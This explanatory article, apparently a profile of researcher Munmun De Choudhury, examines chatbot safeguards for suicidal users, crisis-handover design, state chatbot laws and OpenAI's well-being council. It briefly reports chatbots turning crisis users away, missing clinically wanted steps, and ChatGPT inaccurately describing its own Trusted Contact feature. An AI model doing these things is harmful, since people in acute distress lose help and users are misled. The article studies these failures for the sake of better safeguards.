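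OpenAI has published figures on a gentler measure, reminders to take a break. When teenagers were shown a reminder, nearly half of their chats paused or ended within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but it gave no comparison with similar chats that had no reminder. Many of those chats might have ended soon anyway, since teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

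### What other chatbots do

Most other chatbots mainly refer people to a helpline. When The Verge tested several in December 2025, Character.AI, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek all pointed its reporter to crisis lines in the United States. Some added a few international numbers or asked for the reporter's location to look up local help. An American number may be useless to someone abroad, and an expert quoted in the article warned that people in acute distress may then give up or take the unhelpful answer as a sign that things are hopeless. Character.AI said it would roll out more changes internationally in the following months. It had also introduced parental controls in March 2025, six months before OpenAI.

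*DistressBench* (2026), a broader and more recent comparison, scored 25 leading models against criteria that clinicians had written for each crisis. The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Clinicians' replies scored 98.7%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step that clinicians wanted for connecting the person with help. Models were particularly weak at calming the situation, with a median score of 46%.

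This matters for De Choudhury's project because, although a chatbot's makers could use better warning signs to know when to act, many of the failures in this test came after the model had already detected the danger.

### Can anyone see a suicide coming?

One objection to this approach is that even specialists predict suicide badly. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* describes Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist who lost three patients to suicide, none of whom had told him they intended to harm themselves. It also cites a review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death.

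But people may tell a chatbot what they deny to a doctor, as Sophie Rottenberg did, and a chatbot doesn't need to predict anything to recognize an open disclosure. The objection is stronger for people who say nothing or whose crisis comes on suddenly. Marisa Russello, whose story Techdirt also retells, was not suicidal when she went to the cinema with her husband one evening. By the time she got home, she had decided to die, and someone interrupted her attempt. A detector would have found nothing beforehand, and a one-hour review might have come too late. In such cases, the chatbot's immediate reply matters more than whom it notifies.

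### People who name nobody

An opt-in feature does nothing for users who never turn it on, and many may not know it exists. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) opened a new ChatGPT account and saw no mention of Trusted Contact during set-up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature does not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone in distress is typing. A spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many notices it has sent, or whether anyone was safer as a result.

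Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. That would cost OpenAI little, and it would help people like the members of psychologist Ursula Whiteside's peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Those who took part in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

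A prompt at sign-up would do less for people who have never told anyone. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which makes it hard to name someone as a contact. People with no close relationships may have nobody to name. The feature De Choudhury endorsed offers very little to such people, who were the subject of her best-known remark.

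### Will people stop confiding?

Alerts might also teach users to keep quiet. The Social Science Research Council has published a related warning that letting AI edit or shape crisis counsellors' replies can erode trust and may put people off seeking help later. A reader commenting on the Techdirt article claimed to have learned in fourth grade not to answer certain questions honestly when a parent, psychiatrist or teacher asked. That is only an anecdote, but designers should worry about users reacting the same way.

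Trusted Contact has sensible protections to keep alerts from making users hold back. Users choose the contact, are told before a notice might go out, and know that it will not quote them. Teenagers have less control because their alerts go to a parent, and some teenagers will be writing about trouble at home. They can also get around the system by using an account registered to an adult. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, these accounts never switched to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13. Nobody seems to have measured how many users hold back because of alerts. If many do, the loss would be considerable, since the detector works only on what people type.

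### When a handover feels like a rejection

A chatbot that "stops", as De Choudhury wants, risks turning the user away. John Torous, the psychiatrist on the panel she moderated, told Crisis Now that a chatbot faced with a suicidal user usually says "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". Dayo had roughly that experience with the red warning in *The Typing Cure*.

A chatbot can keep talking to a user while suggesting human help. In Psychiatric Times (2025), Whiteside proposed that chatbots share true stories from people who have survived suicidal thoughts and guide users through simple steps, such as paced breathing or cold water, before directing them to another person. These steps allow time for someone to respond, which matters if a reviewer needs up to an hour and a friend may be asleep.

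It would probably be better for the chatbot to stop the ordinary conversation but keep the user company until a person answers. Her remark could be read that way. This rule would still need a limit, because a chatbot that comforts someone well enough may give them a reason not to call.

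## Who should hold chatbot companies to account, and what is her own role?

Someone outside a chatbot company has to be able to check its rule for handing over users in crisis, because the company could quietly drop that rule a year later. De Choudhury has said little in public about who should do the checking. Her most direct statement on chatbots is the 2023 paper, in which she calls for external audits, published test results and independent bodies to set standards. Her press comments on regulation mostly concern social media, and applying them to chatbots takes some inference.

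### Changing the product instead of banning it

In an older Wired article that Georgia Tech excerpts, she said tech companies "are barely scratching the surface" of what they might do to support young users. She opposed an outright ban on social media, because teenagers also use it to explore who they are, find a community and learn about mental health. She preferred laws that push companies to rethink the mechanisms that keep young people scrolling longer than they want to.

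Much of this carries over to chatbots. For example, a law could stop a chatbot from ending every reply with a question that invites another message, and people could still talk to it at 2 a.m. But a design law is harder to write for chatbots than for social media, because the warmth that keeps someone talking to a chatbot may also be what helps them. What keeps people on a social media feed, such as notifications, is a set of separate features that a regulator can list.

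Her fullest recent comments on regulation are about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in Georgia Tech's *What Meta's Settlement Means, and What It Doesn’t* (2026). Without admitting wrongdoing, Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle a lawsuit in which states accused it of breaking consumer protection law and targeting teenagers with addictive features. It must also set daily time limits for users under 18, silence notifications during school hours and remove children under 13.

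De Choudhury called the settlement "a reasonable start". She told Georgia Tech that researchers have not settled whether less screen time improves mental health, and that regulators should also look at how young people spend their screen time. She expects teenagers who can't use Instagram at night to go to TikTok, which would mean "not mitigating the harm but shifting it elsewhere". Some of the terms depend on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures.

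That worry probably applies even more to chatbots. People who leave Instagram lose touch with their friends' posts, but a user who dislikes one chatbot's safeguards can open another in seconds, or run a freely available model at home where no company sees the conversation. A rule that binds only the largest companies could push some of the people most at risk towards products with no safeguards.

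She also wants regulators to count the use of children's data as a harm, since minors "can't meaningfully consent" to companies training AI models on it. She recommends a federal "right to be forgotten", like the European Union's, which would let people have their data deleted. This right would help less after a company has trained a model on the data, because deleting the data does not remove what the model learned from it.

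De Choudhury hopes the settlement sets a precedent for active oversight. It provides for an independent auditor, and states can ask a court to penalise Meta without starting a new case. But Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute says in Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then be unable to read the reports themselves and would have to trust the regulators' interpretation.

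### What the January 2026 panel proposed

The National Academy of Medicine panel that De Choudhury moderated was more specific about chatbots. These are the panellists' views, not hers or the academy's. According to the National Academy of Medicine, they suggested that developers should:

- limit how long a user can talk, or reset the chatbot's memory every day, so that harmful ideas do not grow over long conversations
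- stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals
- connect users with crisis services immediately at any sign of distress
- never let a chatbot share information on lethal means of suicide
- stop using minors' data to make money or to personalise the service.

The ban on fake licences is the easiest to enforce because a tester can ask the chatbot whether it is a therapist. The proposal on minors' data is close to De Choudhury's position.

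Resetting the memory is more difficult because, although it would break up long conversations, it would also erase the record that OpenAI's safety summaries rely on. A company could keep the safety notes and wipe everything else, but users might not like a chatbot that remembers only their worst moments. Limits on talking time are also questionable, given De Choudhury's doubts about limits on screen time.

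Referring people at "any signal of distress" would reach many who are sad but in no danger. That does much less harm than alerting a friend or parent by mistake. But an automatic referral can feel like a rejection, so the wording matters.

The panellists doubted that the federal government could ever regulate chatbots well, since the rules would have to change as fast as the technology. According to the academy's summary, chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude escape federal regulation because their makers do not offer them for diagnosing or treating disease. That is true of medical device rules, but not of all federal regulation. The Federal Trade Commission can act against any company's unfair or deceptive practices, and it opened an inquiry into chatbot makers in September 2025.

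Instead of federal rules, the panel imagined a new body that would publish testing protocols and press companies to adopt safeguards. John Torous also suggested that the public could help by giving chatbots standard quizzes and recording their responses. Volunteers could find many failures this way but could not make companies fix them.

### What the law requires

New York and California have gone further than the panel expected of Washington. Both passed rules on companion chatbots in 2025, after several deaths, while Illinois restricted AI therapy. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the New York and California rules with an Australian code and OpenAI's own policies.

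| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, apparently including ChatGPT | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise; publish a protocol for suicidal users and refer them to crisis services; remind minors to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them | Injured users, who can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
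| New York, companion law | Operators of AI companions; coverage of ChatGPT is unclear | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services; say that the chatbot is not human at the start and every three hours | The attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Illinois, therapy law | Anyone offering therapy in the state | Leave therapy and treatment decisions to licensed professionals, who may use AI for paperwork and some other support | The state's professional regulator, which can fine up to $10,000 per violation |
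| Australia, online safety code | Generative AI services and platforms that distribute models | Assess the risk of harmful content; check users' ages if the risk is high; add safeguards or check ages if it is medium | The eSafety Commissioner, with penalties up to A$49.9 million |

California's and New York's laws differ in coverage because their exemptions are worded differently. California exempts a chatbot "used only for" purposes such as productivity or technical help, which clearly does not describe ChatGPT. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one of them. Fraser and colleagues want New York to settle the question by including general-purpose chatbots, since many of the worst known cases involved them. They also write that victims can sue under both laws, but New York's statute gives enforcement to the attorney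 general.

The Illinois law fits the conclusion of De Choudhury's 2023 paper that no LLM can replace a therapist. But the law mainly affects products marketed as therapy, and ChatGPT is not. A person in Illinois may therefore lose access to a chatbot that clinicians helped build and turn to one built without their help.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human probably do little. Fraser and colleagues point to research showing that people can respond emotionally to a chatbot while knowing what it is. De Choudhury made a similar point about labels on AI-generated content. New York's three-hour interval between reminders is also long, so most users would probably see only the opening notice. The European Union's AI Act requires a similar disclosure.

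California's law does more for transparency. Operators must publish their suicide protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Outsiders will then know the number of referrals, but not whether anyone got help or how many people the chatbot should have referred but didn't.

Critics of mandatory age checks argue that barring young people from chatbots most harms those with few other sources of support. A gay teenager with hostile parents may have good reasons to confide in a chatbot. Fraser and colleagues answer that the rules they examined still give young people access to safer chatbots. They add that companies should introduce restrictions gradually and with notice, because losing a chatbot suddenly can cause distress, as Qiao's story in *The Typing Cure* suggests.

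The reply is good only if the safer chatbot works, and Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's teen version cast doubt on that. If it doesn't work, a teenager could lose the adult version and get little extra protection.

Fraser and colleagues would go beyond lists of specific duties and give companion chatbot providers an open-ended duty of care towards their users. Such a duty could cover the slow harms that De Choudhury studies and that rules about suicidal messages miss, such as when a user gradually stops seeing friends. But companies would not know exactly what they had to do, and courts might work it out only after someone had been harmed.

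OpenAI's own policies go further than either state's law on emotional reliance, because they require ChatGPT to respect users' relationships with other people and to respond when someone relies on it too heavily. Fraser and colleagues consider them the most sophisticated approach so far to harmful relationships with chatbots. But nobody outside the company can enforce them, and OpenAI can change them at any time.

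### The OpenAI council

De Choudhury has some influence over those policies as a member of the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025, a month after the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry, as Ammon News reported in *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry*. The council advises the company on what healthy interactions with AI look like, how chatbots should behave in sensitive situations, and which safeguards would help. OpenAI invited her for her knowledge of how digital resources affect young people's mental health, according to Georgia Tech's *Professor to Advise OpenAI on Improving Well-Being Through ChatGPT* (2025).

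The council started with eight members, whom Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists. By June 2026 OpenAI's page named six:

- David Bickham, who studies young people's social media use at Boston Children's Hospital
- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI
- Munmun De Choudhury
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College who also co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health
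- David Mohr, who directs a centre for behavioural technology at Northwestern University
- Robert K. Ross, a former paediatrician and head of a health foundation.

The two missing names are Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change.

Belanger criticised OpenAI for leaving suicide prevention specialists off the council, an odd gap given that the Raine family had sued only weeks earlier. OpenAI separately consults a network of physicians and other clinicians, some of whom work in crisis intervention, which partly answers the criticism. These clinicians test how ChatGPT responds and help shape its behaviour, which may matter more day to day than a seat on the council. But the council advises on OpenAI's broader approach, including what to build, and a suicide specialist would have been useful there within months.

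### The dispute over erotic chats

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to early 2026.

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for erotic chats, and the members reportedly objected unanimously. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the members thought these chats could make users emotionally dependent in an unhealthy way, and they expected minors to find ways to access them. One unnamed member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". A unanimous objection would include De Choudhury's, but she does not appear to have discussed it in public.

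The concern about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age detection software at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder reports about 100 million under-age users a week, so a 12% error rate would give about 12 million of them access to adult mode.

OpenAI told the council that it would go ahead anyway. In early March it postponed the launch but said adult mode was still coming. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely and promised "long-term research" on explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that existing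 restrictions on erotic content remained.

The timing suggests that the council was not responsible for this outcome. OpenAI heard its objections in January and carried on. By the time the company gave up the plan, engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, staff were asking what the feature had to do with the company's mission, and investors saw little money in it. The Next Web suspects that the investors' objection was decisive. The council's warnings were not enough to stop the plan, though they may have helped people inside the company who already had doubts.

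### Is she more useful inside or outside?

The best argument for advising OpenAI is that an adviser can change a product before anyone uses it. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked some of its future members which parental controls to build first and how to alert parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their advice shaped the tone of the alerts. Common Sense Media could test the alerts only once families already depended on them. An adviser can also press the company to run randomised trials of its safeguards.

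OpenAI, however, writes that it remains "responsible for the decisions we make". That is fair, since the company should not blame its advisers for a failure, but it also means the council cannot veto its decisions.

A more serious problem is that anyone who relied on OpenAI's announcements would think that its advisers mostly approve of what it does. The company included De Choudhury's praise in its announcement of Trusted Contact, while the council's objection to erotic chats came out through a newspaper. Fraser and colleagues warn that self-regulation can turn into "ethics washing", where a company makes a show of ethics mainly for its reputation. The council could serve that purpose even if every member gives frank advice in private.

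De Choudhury also has financial and professional ties to the industry. According to Georgia Tech, Google funds her project on crisis escalation, and she was once part of a Microsoft Research team that studied depression. OpenAI did not say in its announcement of the council whether it pays the members. Google and OpenAI are rivals, so she does not depend on either one alone, but both would rather hear that chatbots need better safeguards than that people in distress should not use them.

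There is no sign that these ties produced her views. She already preferred changing designs to banning products before Google funded the project or OpenAI invited her, and the 2023 paper recommended audits and outside standards that companies might find inconvenient. A conflict of interest can still affect which questions a researcher pursues and how bluntly she talks about a company that shares its plans with her.

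Outside critics have ties to chatbot companies too. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, supports the Youth AI Safety Institute, according to OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*. The institute still published its damaging results on ChatGPT's teen protections. It could do so because it controls its own reports, and that control probably matters more than who funds it.

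OpenAI could give its council some of the same freedom by letting members publish their advice alongside the company's reply, starting with the January objections to erotic chats.
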